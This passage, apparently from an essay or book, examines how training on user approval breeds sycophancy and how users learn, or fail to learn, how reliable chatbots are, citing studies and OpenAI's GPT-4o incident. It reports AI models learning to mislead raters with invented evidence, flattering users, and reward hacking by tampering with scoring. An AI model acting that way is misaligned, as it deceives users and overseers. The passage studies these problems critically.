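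This process rewards approval, and approval follows accuracy only as far as raters can recognise a correct answer when they see one. Suppose a thousand self-employed people ask whether they can deduct the cost of an ordinary suit for meeting clients, and that the correct answer is no. Of those who receive the correct answer, 70% approve. Of those who hear that they can deduct the suit, 90% approve, except that anyone who discovers the mistake before rating the answer disapproves. If *d* is the share who discover it, approval for the wrong answer is

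0.9 × (1 − *d*)

This falls below 0.7 only when *d* is greater than about 22%. If fewer users than that catch the mistake before rating the answer, training on their ratings will make the wrong answer more common. Learning of the mistake from a tax office letter eight months later won't help, because they will already have submitted their ratings.

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Raters also often preferred the truth, so training on their judgements can improve accuracy too. The danger is in questions where raters can't easily spot a pleasing or plausible error.

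In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge, within 3 to 10 minutes, whether a model's outputs were correct. Some people judged answers to questions about long passages, and others judged programs written to solve coding problems. The researchers knew the right answers and compared outputs from before and after the model was trained on human feedback. After training, the outputs convinced people more often, but the model was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18.3 for the programs.

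Changes in the outputs explain this. On the reading questions, the trained model more often invented or selectively chose evidence and arranged it into a consistent argument. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that a hurried person would try. Nobody had trained the model to mislead, but training had favoured whatever won approval, including these features.

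The experiment is now old, and Wen and colleagues deliberately gave their participants little time, so we can't use its figures to estimate how often current chatbots mislead people. But the time limit is fairly realistic, since few users spend even three minutes checking an answer before they rate it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which by the company's own count had 500 million weekly users. It described the problem in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

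The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It didn't claim that the ratings alone had caused the problem, and outsiders can't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

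OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy. It released the update based on the other results, which it later called the wrong decision. The users' approval was part of the evidence that misled OpenAI, as one would expect if the model's fault was pleasing them.

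OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended and had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. A developer's concern for its reputation ought to prompt this kind of correction, and it did so here because users posted examples of absurd praise that anyone could see was wrong. Users would not have posted such examples if an update had made the chatbot slightly worse at tax deductions without changing its tone.

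### Whether agreeable answers win trust

Training on users' reactions may not remove flattery, because users may reward it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, including in cases that involved deception or other harm. In experiments with 2,405 participants, some discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants who received the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again.

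The experiments asked who was at fault in a quarrel, a question with no verifiable answer, and most measured what people intended to do after a brief exchange. The results may not extend to factual questions, such as when a filing is due. But they show that flattery can raise a person's trust in a chatbot even when its advice is no better. A developer that trains on approval, or keeps whichever version brings people back, would then be selecting for flattery.

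Sycophancy doesn't always increase users' trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang had 224 people talk to chatbots that either kept to a position or moved towards the user's, and that were either complimentary or neutral in tone. Moving towards the user's view raised trust when the tone was neutral. It lowered trust when the chatbot was complimentary, apparently because people found the combination of agreement and compliments less authentic. But users may penalise only the sycophancy they detect, so training on their reactions could favour sycophancy they don't notice.

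For the translator, this is the worst way for surplus risk to seem to disappear. The chatbot's answers may be no more accurate than in her first year, but they agree with her more and are more persuasive, so she doubts them less. Someone who saw only her growing confidence and the product's rising ratings might conclude that reliance had produced warranted trust.

### Where the world supplies the verdict

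Approval is a risky reward because it is only a proxy for correctness. In some fields, such as mathematics and programming, a developer can reward correct answers directly, because a computer can check them however confidently the model presents them. DeepSeek-AI (2025), the Chinese company behind *DeepSeek-R1*, trained an experimental model this way, using fixed rules to check mathematical answers and test cases to check code, with no human ratings in the reward. The model's success rate on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

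Those problems came from prepared collections, so the model improved without anyone relying on it. But everyday use can supply similar training material. When a programmer asks for a correction and then runs the project's tests, the results show whether the correction worked. With the programmer's permission, the model's developer can train on those results. Failures from real work are especially valuable because they come from tasks people actually bring to the system, including ones nobody thought to put in a collection.

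The company that makes Cursor, a code editor, has described a product that learns from use in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). The editor suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. In the post's example, training gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

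0.75*p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion is worth making only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The company reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

These are a vendor's own figures, and accepting a suggestion is still a form of approval. But acceptance is better evidence than a thumbs-up on tax advice, because the programmers whose reactions train the model can largely tell when it is wrong. They can read the suggestion, know what they were trying to write and will soon run the result.

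Tests also have gaps. The research organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had obtained high scores by interfering with the scoring. For example, a model asked to make a program run faster might alter the timer instead. A developer who rewarded the score would train the model to do this more often. Better tests can close such gaps, and experts can inspect a sample of the high-scoring results. Both cost money, and developers must first suspect that a gap exists.

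Tax advice falls between programming and personal quarrels in how easily mistakes come to light. A company that also files its customers' returns learns which ones the tax office rejects, and could use those rejections to correct its chatbot. Wrong dates and invalid claims would become rarer as more people relied on it. But the tax office accepts a return that omits a deduction the customer could have claimed, so that return would enter the training data as a success.

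## What users can learn from relying

The translator also counts the answer that omitted the deduction as a success, which distorts what she can learn about how reliable the chatbot already is. To learn this from experience, she needs to find out about its errors and adjust her trust to the evidence, and the past record has to be relevant to her next question. Each of these conditions can fail even if she keeps checking some answers.

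### Errors that stay hidden

Suppose a system is right with probability *r*, and a user notices an error with probability *d*. She sees a failure only when the system is wrong and she notices, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*d*. Everything else looks like a success, so

apparent accuracy = 1 − (1 − *r*)*d*

If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user notices one in four of its errors, it will seem to her to be right 95% of the time, because in a hundred answers it makes 20 errors and she notices only five.

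Careful reasoning doesn't protect her. Suppose she begins with no idea of the chatbot's accuracy and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In Bayesian statistics, where people revise a starting view (called a prior) as results come in, her estimate after *s* successes and *f* failures should then be

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

Over 20 uses the chatbot makes four errors, and she notices one. She counts 19 successes and one failure, so her estimate is 20/22, or about 0.91. If she had noticed all four errors, it would have been 17/22, or about 0.77. Her arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the first estimate uses the wrong counts.

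Using the chatbot for longer makes this worse, because she becomes far more certain of an estimate that is too high. After the 20 uses, she would still put the chance that its accuracy is 80% or lower at about 6%. After 200 uses at the same rates, the chatbot has made 40 errors and she has noticed 10. Her estimate is then about 95%, which is 15 points too high, and she would put the chance that its accuracy is 80% or lower at less than one in a million.

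If she knew *d*, the share of errors she notices, she could correct for the ones she misses. She notices errors in 5% of answers, and dividing that by a *d* of 0.25 gives the true error rate of 20%. But to estimate *d*, she has to check a sample of answers against an outside source.

Hidden errors can also make the worse of two systems look better. Suppose a second chatbot is right 90% of the time, and she notices 80% of its mistakes. Its apparent accuracy is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 92%, which is lower than the first chatbot's 95%, even though the first makes twice as many errors. The training on human feedback that Wen and colleagues studied made a model's errors harder to catch.

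People probably notice only the errors that look wrong. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by language models. They ran the survey online between December 2024 and January 2025 and asked mostly open questions. Of the 187 participants who used such models, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% weren't sure. More than half of those who had come across one said they recognized it by its poor content, such as answers that were inconsistent or went against common sense. They would have missed a false answer that was consistent and sensible, so some of the 18% who reported no hallucinations may have met many without noticing.

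Checking solves this problem for the answers she checks, but showing that the error rate is low takes many checks. Suppose she compares 30 answers with an official source and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of 30 correct answers in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. Her 30 checks therefore can't rule out an error rate of up to about 10%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper limit at 95% confidence as roughly 3/*n* when *n* checked cases contain no errors, so she would need 300 correct answers in a row to bring the limit down to 1%.

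Suppose she has also acted on 270 answers that she didn't check. These don't lower the limit of 10%, because an unchecked answer looks the same to her whether it was right or wrong. So although she has now used the chatbot 300 times without a known error, she can't conclude that it is wrong at most 1% of the time. The 270 answers would be evidence of the chatbot's accuracy only if she had reason to think that she would have noticed errors without checking, as she would notice a wrong filing date when the penalty arrived.

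### Learning with and without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments that directly tested whether people learn how reliable an AI system is by using it. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing the data.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the water. Participants then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with "an advisor", and answered again. The advisor was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, the helpful assistant always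 argued for the right answer, the mixed assistant did so half the time and the unhelpful assistant never did. In the fifth, every assistant disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one of those they had been least sure about. The helpful assistant won over 95% of its participants, the mixed assistant 80% and the unhelpful assistant 61%, so the students learned something from the feedback. But 61% is high for an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row, especially since, on a question with two answers, an advisor always being wrong is a good reason to choose the other answer. The students were unsure enough that about 40% could have been expected to switch by chance, but the unhelpful assistant still did significantly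 better than that.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The helpful, mixed and unhelpful assistants persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of them, respectively. Jones and colleagues think withholding the answers is closer to ordinary use, because people mostly ask about things they don't know. The outcome of dietary or financial advice may take years to appear. A job application may be rejected for reasons that have little to do with the advice the applicant followed, and some historical or personal questions are never settled.

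The percentages in the paper's abstract are different because they come from Experiment 3. The first two experiments had taken place at different times, so the researchers now assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. They also made the assistant's task harder by having it always argue for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Among students who talked with an assistant and received feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded 67% and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded 38% and the unhelpful one 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

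| Experiment | Fifth question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, feedback | Least sure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | Least sure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, feedback | Sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | Sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, feedback, AI advisor | Sure, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, feedback, human advisor | Sure, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | – |

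The fall from 61% in Experiment 1 to 21% in Experiment 3 therefore doesn't mean the second group of students learned more, since people are harder to talk out of an answer they are sure of. Learning shows in the gap between the helpful and unhelpful assistants. With feedback, that gap was 34 points in Experiment 1 and 46 points in Experiment 3. Without feedback, there was no reliable gap in either experiment.

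Some students in Experiment 3 saw a one-line message claiming that a particular answer was correct, instead of having a conversation with the assistant. With feedback, 25% followed the message after four correct ones and 6% after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation made the assistant much more persuasive overall, but the pattern of learning was similar with and without it, so students may just have been learning how well a signal predicted the right answer.

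Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "starts high and is lost rather than gained". Participants in Experiment 2 did follow the assistant from the beginning, but the results of Experiment 3 suggest that people can also gain trust. There, the helpful assistant persuaded 67% of students who saw that it had been right and 38% of those who didn't, although the paper doesn't test this difference separately.

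### The comparison with human advisors

For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited American adults online. Some of them played the advisor, and the other advisors were GPT-5, which replaced the GPT-4.5 used in earlier experiments. Everyone received feedback, and advisors were either helpful or mixed. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. A good record raised the AI's success on the fifth question from 55% to 90%. For human advisors, the difference between 45% and 51% was not significant.

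The human advisors were other participants, not experts, so we can't infer that people trust a chatbot more than a human expert. They had to defend an answer the researchers had assigned to them and often had little idea why it might be true. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One explained that helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". A participant could learn from the feedback that such an advisor had been right and still have no reason to trust the advisor's next explanation. The researchers didn't say which advisors were AI, but 94% of participants who talked with GPT-5 worked it out.

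### What participants said afterwards

Participants also rated their advisors from 1 to 7 at the end. In Experiment 1, their average likelihood of following the advisor in a real situation was 4.1 for the helpful assistant, 3.9 for the mixed one and 2.5 for the unhelpful one. Ratings of how often it had said something incorrect were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6. So students considered the unhelpful assistant unreliable, although 61% had just adopted its answer. This looks like as-if reliance, but students gave their ratings after learning whether the fifth answer was right, so some may have lost their trust only then.

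Without feedback, students in Experiment 2 still rated the helpful assistant as being wrong less often than the others, at 3.0 compared with 4.0 for each of them. Its reliability rating was 4.5 compared with 3.9, a difference too small to count as evidence. Students seem to have sensed something about the errors without acting on it. Experiment 3 didn't reproduce even this result, because students' estimates of how often the assistant erred followed its record only when they had feedback.

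In Experiment 4, a good record raised the AI advisor's reliability rating from 4.0 to 5.4, but a human advisor's only from 3.8 to 4.3. Participants gave the AI more credit even though they thought helpful advisors of both kinds had seldom been wrong, with ratings of 2.4 for the AI and 2.8 for the humans.

Students were also poor at working out why an assistant had been wrong. In Experiment 1, they rated the explanation that the unhelpful assistant had made errors at 5.7, and the true explanation, that it had been told to mislead them, at 5.9. The difference matters to a user deciding what to do next, because a source that makes honest mistakes may be reliable on easier questions, while one told to mislead may be least reliable when it sounds most convincing.

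The first three experiments used students at one American university, and only students took part without feedback. Everyone had five short conversations in one session, far less experience than people get from months of use, and no money was at stake. GPT-4.5 is no longer available to developers. More importantly, the researchers told the models to persuade people of a given answer, while an ordinary chatbot usually gives wrong answers by accident and may defend them less skilfully. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people follow a chatbot's mistakes in daily life. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is more dependable because Experiment 3 confirmed it with random assignment.

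### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People can sometimes judge human advisors without learning the right answers. In a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), as Jones and colleagues describe it, participants guessed the years of historical events and received another person's estimate with a range around it. Anyone with a rough idea of when the American constitution was written can tell that an advisor who dates it to 1450 doesn't know. An advisor who gives a range from 1100 to 2020 evidently doesn't know either, whereas an estimate of 1778 suggests some knowledge.

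The translator has some of this protection. She would notice if the chatbot put her filing date in the wrong season, but probably not if the date was off by a day. The participants who talked with an AI assistant had less protection, because an answer to a two-option question can't be wildly wrong, and the assistant could explain away an answer that sounded odd.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people without feedback judged advisors partly by how confidently the advisors agreed with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found a similar habit with machine advice. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. People made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. The first 20 were cases that most people judged confidently.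 Three models were each correct on 70% of these cases, but one agreed with the majority on 40% of them, one on 70% and one on all of them.

The three models made identical predictions on ten further cases. People who had used the model that always agreed with the majority were more likely to follow their model's predictions than people who had used the one that agreed least, including when the predictions were wrong. They also thought their model was more accurate and more competent, though all three were equally accurate.

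The majority was wrong about six of the first 20 cases. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes, so it could not have corrected any of them. The model that agreed least was right about all six, although it was wrong about six others. People relied more on the model that always agreed. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) reported something similar. It compared decision aids that made human-like errors with aids whose errors were the opposite of human ones, and people perceived the human-like aids as more accurate, useful and predictable.

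Agreement is not worthless as evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability *q*, and her errors are independent of the system's. Then

chance of agreement = *qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

If she is right 80% of the time, she will agree on 74% of questions with a system that is right 90% of the time, and on 62% with one that is right 70% of the time. She can tell the better system from the worse one, though a 20-point difference in accuracy becomes a 12-point difference in agreement. If she is right only half the time, she will agree with every system on half the questions, however accurate it is.

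Jones and colleagues built that last case into their experiments. They chose the first four questions so that each participant had been right about two and wrong about two, and every assistant agreed with the participant on two. Participants therefore could not tell from agreement which assistants were reliable. People may learn more without feedback on subjects they know well than these results suggest. But *q* is low on the questions people usually bring to a chatbot.

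Even a little outside information about a model's accuracy can replace agreement as the basis for users' reliance. Lu and Yin repeated their experiment with 466 people, telling them after the first 20 cases that the model had been right about either 50% or 80% of those cases. People then followed the more accurate model more, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. A single published accuracy figure could therefore help a user distinguish more accurate models from less accurate ones when her own impressions could not, provided the figure covered the sort of question she asks.

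### What people conclude from errors

A user may notice an error without thinking less of the system. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the helpful assistant won 83% of its disagreements with students, and the unhelpful one won 53%. The students had been confident about these questions and often saw through false arguments. Yet on the fifth question, which they were unsure about, they followed both assistants equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

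This adds to the effect of hidden errors. Suppose the translator notices a quarter of the chatbot's errors but blames half of those on her own misunderstanding. Only one error in eight then counts against the chatbot, so if it is right 80% of the time, it will seem to her to be right 97.5% of the time.

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. Unchanged trust doesn't necessarily mean that a user failed to learn. One respondent had been "very skeptical from the beginning", and someone who already expects errors has little reason to revise her opinion when she finds one. Others lost trust for reasons unrelated to their own experience with the system. One respondent, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, became alarmed only on seeing the survey's example of a hallucination.

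Ryser and colleagues conclude that users calibrate their trust to the context. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because they didn't compare each person's trust with the accuracy of the answers that person received. Some respondents also said they always checked the model's output, yet accepted its summaries without question.

About one in nine respondents said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", and gave a figure of 70–80% for information that had to be correct. This is a sensible policy for relying on the chatbot, but it doesn't show that the respondent had learned how often the chatbot is right.

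Seeing errors can also lower trust too far. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people gave feedback to a machine-learning system. Giving feedback lowered their trust and their estimate of the system's accuracy on tasks with an objectively correct answer, but not on matters of opinion. The drop occurred whether or not the system improved in response, and may have occurred because correcting a system draws attention to its mistakes. Reliance could therefore make a system more trustworthy through users' corrections while lowering those users' trust in it.

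Feedback may also leave old assumptions in place. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants estimated how well another agent would do on 16 sets of problems and learned its actual score after each set. Some assessed an AI system and others a human with about the same accuracy. At the end, when the agent was highly accurate, participants still rated the AI about 0.6 points higher than the human. Both groups had received the same kind of evidence, but they seem to have started with different expectations and never fully given them up.

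### Why a good record may not transfer

Suppose the translator checks every answer, finds all the errors and draws the right conclusion. She then has an accurate record of how the system did on the questions she asked, but her next question may be different.

Of her 30 checked answers, all of them right, 28 might concern ordinary filing dates and two her year abroad. The full record is consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%, but that limit applies only to questions drawn from the same mixture. She has only two answers about the year abroad, and a chatbot that got such questions wrong 78% of the time would still get both right about 5% of the time. If it is right about them 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, it will get both right 36% of the time. Her two successes therefore give her hardly any reason to trust a third answer.

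Formal testing has the same problem. He, Bharos and Gadiraju point out in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* that machine-learning models perform differently on data unlike their training data, so a score from one dataset can mislead users about performance on another. A user who gains confidence is likely to run into this problem, because she will start asking the system harder questions than the ones that gave her that confidence.

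Errors can concentrate on questions that look no harder than the rest. When GPT-5 argued for the right answer in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it made false statements in only 23 conversations. Eleven of these were about a single question, whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. GPT-5 repeatedly said that Mount Everest would be about 0.15 mm tall at that scale, but the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. Someone who asked only about canoes and balloons would have seen hardly any sign of this weakness.

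How easily users can discover errors also varies by question. Despite its instructions, GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up a false position during a conversation. It did so 54% of the time on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. On 11 of the 30 questions, neither model ever did. A user who had seen the assistant admit its mistakes about sourdough might expect it to do the same on other subjects, and so take its persistence there as a sign that it was right.

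Even when a user's question stays the same, the model answering it may change. After the switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 in Experiment 4, the share of conversations in which the model flattered participants fell from 40% to 8% on the same questions. When it had to defend a false answer, GPT-4.5 backed down in 4.6% of conversations, while GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. GPT-5 also made misleading statements in more of these conversations, 84% compared with 66%. A participant who had learned to recognise GPT-4.5's errors by its hesitation would have lost that clue after the switch.

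AI companies often replace their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and announced plans to remove it from ChatGPT on 14 October, less than six months later, according to 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* ("Farewell, GPT-5.5", 2026). The date had not changed when the report appeared on 4 October. Developers can keep using the model in their own software, as Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* explains, but people who use it through ChatGPT have to switch to another model.

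In this case the user sees a new name, but a product can also change under the same name. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* describes an update meant to make the model's answers more natural, better structured and easier to read. None of these aims concerns accuracy, so a user who found the new answers clearer would have no reason to expect them to be right more often, and she couldn't assume that their accuracy had stayed the same.

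A newer model will often be better on average, and a developer's earlier models are some evidence about its next one. But a model can improve on average and still get worse at one person's questions. Only the new model's own answers are direct evidence about it, and users have little time to check them before it is replaced. If a model were replaced after six months, a user who checked one answer a week would have 26 checked answers. Even if all were correct, the rule of three would still allow an error rate as high as about 12%. To lower that limit to 1%, she would need to check 11 or 12 answers every week without finding an error.

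The translator asks for her filing date once a year. GPT-5.5 could be released and retired between two of her questions, so she may never get two answers from the same model. To learn how reliable the current model is on tax dates, she needs results from someone who has tested it on many such questions.

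## Whether users keep checking

Independent test results would help the translator with her tax question, but nobody tests chatbots on most of what people ask them. She has to check the other answers herself, and keep checking, because last year's record is weak evidence about this year's model. She can do this while acting as if she trusts the chatbot. MacKenzie and Moore think that people who feign trust often do stay vigilant, but they don't claim that the vigilance lasts, and a person who is free to check may still stop.

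### When a check is worth making

Suppose the translator starts using a chatbot at work to find the right terms for machine parts in technical manuals. Looking up a term in a specialist dictionary takes her 3 minutes. A wrong term costs her 30 minutes on average, because the client's reviewer sends the page back and she has to revise it. If the chatbot gets 20% of terms wrong, a check saves her 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average and takes 3, so she should check every term. As with her calls to the tax office, a check is worth making when

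chance of error × cost of an error > cost of the check

With these costs she breaks even at an error rate of 3/30, or 10%.

She doesn't know the true error rate, so she has to estimate it. If her estimate is 5%, she expects a check to save only 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes, half of the 3 minutes it takes, and she stops checking. But her estimate is too low, and over the next hundred terms she saves 300 minutes of checking but spends 600 minutes on revisions, a net loss of five hours.

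She may not learn anything from those five hours. Suppose the reviewer complains about the page without saying which word was wrong, and she traces only one in four of these problems to the chatbot and blames her own phrasing for the rest. She will then see the chatbot fail on 5% of terms, as she expected. If she had kept checking, she would have seen it fail on 20% and had good reason to continue. The same person using the same chatbot can therefore settle into checking or not checking, depending on what she believed at the start. If she settles into not checking, her overtrust becomes entrenched because everything she sees agrees with it.

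This can happen only if she misses more than half of the errors when she isn't checking. Otherwise the chatbot will seem to be wrong at least 10% of the time, which is her break-even point. A programmer will soon go back to checking if AI-written code crashes within the hour whenever it is wrong.

Someone who starts out checking can also end up overtrusting. If the translator begins with no idea of the chatbot's accuracy and revises her estimate as in the earlier Bayesian example, nine correct answers in a row bring her estimated error rate down to 1/11, or about 9%, which is just low enough for her to stop checking. A chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time will get its first nine answers right with a probability of 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so roughly one in seven users who start this way would stop at that point by luck. An unlucky run of early errors does less harm, because a user who overestimates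 the error rate keeps checking and corrects her estimate, unless she gives up on the chatbot.

A busy month can have the same effect. When a deadline is close, 3 minutes may be worth as much to her as 10 minutes at other times, so she is right to skip a 3-minute check that would save her 6 minutes later. But because she isn't checking, she sees few errors, and her estimate may fall so far that she doesn't start checking again after the deadline.

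### How trust can grow without evidence

In those cases, the translator's trust at least responds to evidence, although the evidence is misleading. Her trust could also grow without her learning anything.

One cause is habit. After pasting a few hundred terms from the chatbot into manuals, she no longer decides each time whether to risk using one, so nothing reminds her of her doubts. By then she may trust the chatbot in Nguyen's sense, but habit gives her no reason to expect the next term to be right.

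She may also infer her attitude from her own behaviour. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in *Self-Perception Theory* (1972) that when people's feelings about something are weak or unclear, they work out what they think much as an onlooker would, by looking at what they do. If someone asked the translator whether she trusts the chatbot, she might recall that she has used it every day for a year and conclude that she must trust it. She would then be making O'Neill's inference from use to trust about herself.

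On Bem's theory, people are less likely to infer from their own behavior that they trust something when they can see an outside reason for what they did. Albert knows that he paid the roofers because rain was coming in, so he has little reason to think he trusted them. The same is true of a deliberate user who remembers that she relies on the chatbot because she is short of time. An unreflective user has no such reason in mind and may take trust to be the obvious explanation. Nobody seems to have tested this with chatbots, but the theory suggests that as-if reliance is more likely to turn into unearned trust once people forget why they began.

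Trusting someone can affect how a person interprets later evidence. Karen Jones describes trust as a kind of optimism about the other party that "restricts the inferences we will make about the likely actions of another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, a person who hears that a trusted friend left a shop without paying will probably assume there was a misunderstanding. Jones concludes that trust exposes people to harm because they interpret what they see selectively and can be fooled.

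Jones was writing about agents, but optimism about a chatbot's competence could have a similar effect. Suppose the chatbot suggests an odd-looking name for a valve. A doubtful translator checks the dictionary, while an optimistic one assumes it's an engineering term she hasn't met. As her optimism grows, she notices fewer errors. If the share she notices falls from one in four to one in ten, the chatbot will seem wrong 2% of the time instead of 5%, and her trust will rise again although the chatbot hasn't changed.

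Suspicion can also distort how people interpret evidence. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who takes a friend's lateness as proof that the friend doesn't care about her feelings. A person who relies on a chatbot without trusting or distrusting it is better placed to judge an odd answer than someone who does either, as long as she stays neutral.

### Losing the ability to check

The calculation so far has assumed that a check always finds the error. If a check finds it only with probability *k*, the condition becomes

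chance of error × *k* × cost of an error > cost of the check

With the translator's figures, a check now saves 6*k* minutes, so a 3-minute check is worthwhile only if *k* is more than half. Skill also affects how long a check takes. If she has forgotten so much about hydraulics that she needs 7 minutes to understand the dictionary entry, even a perfect check takes longer than the 6 minutes it saves.

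A user who loses skill may, with good reason, stop checking the chatbot's answers even though she thinks no better of it than before. She has become dependent on it, which looks like trust to an onlooker.

Some evidence suggests that using AI can weaken the skills people need to check it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the system before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between the two periods, so the AI system may not explain the whole drop. If the system does explain much of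 the drop, the doctors had become worse at noticing the growths that it would miss.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who were learning an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use an AI assistant while learning averaged 50% on a later quiz taken without AI, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill programmers need to find errors in AI-written code. Participants who had asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had just let it write the code.

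That experiment covered a single session, and it concerned skills people failed to acquire, not skills they lost. The difference matters for the translator, who learned her trade before chatbots existed. She may get slower at checking but will still recognise many bad terms. A colleague who has used a chatbot since her first day may never learn to recognise them, and may not realise that she is missing them.

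People's confidence in themselves seems to matter too. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they had used it. Respondents who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. We would expect this from the calculation, since the first group expects fewer errors and the second expects to catch more of them. But the survey relied on self-reports, and it can't show whether confidence in AI reduced people's scrutiny or reduced scrutiny raised their confidence.

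### Complacency in the cockpit

Psychologists studied the decline of checking long before chatbots, mostly in aviation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people without flying experience operate a simulated aircraft. Participants steered and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, they had to notice and step in. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed the same throughout, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. In a further experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the gauges caught nearly all the faults the system missed.

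So participants could monitor the system but failed to when it seemed steady and other work needed their attention. Chatbot users are often in this position, since they use the chatbot to free their attention for something else. In a later review, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that experts become complacent too and that practice alone doesn't prevent complacency.

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that missing a fault doesn't prove complacency. A pilot with five instruments to watch should look only rarely at the one that hardly ever fails. Even if he divides his attention perfectly, he will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it does fail. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the pilot should have looked at the instrument and show that he looked less often.

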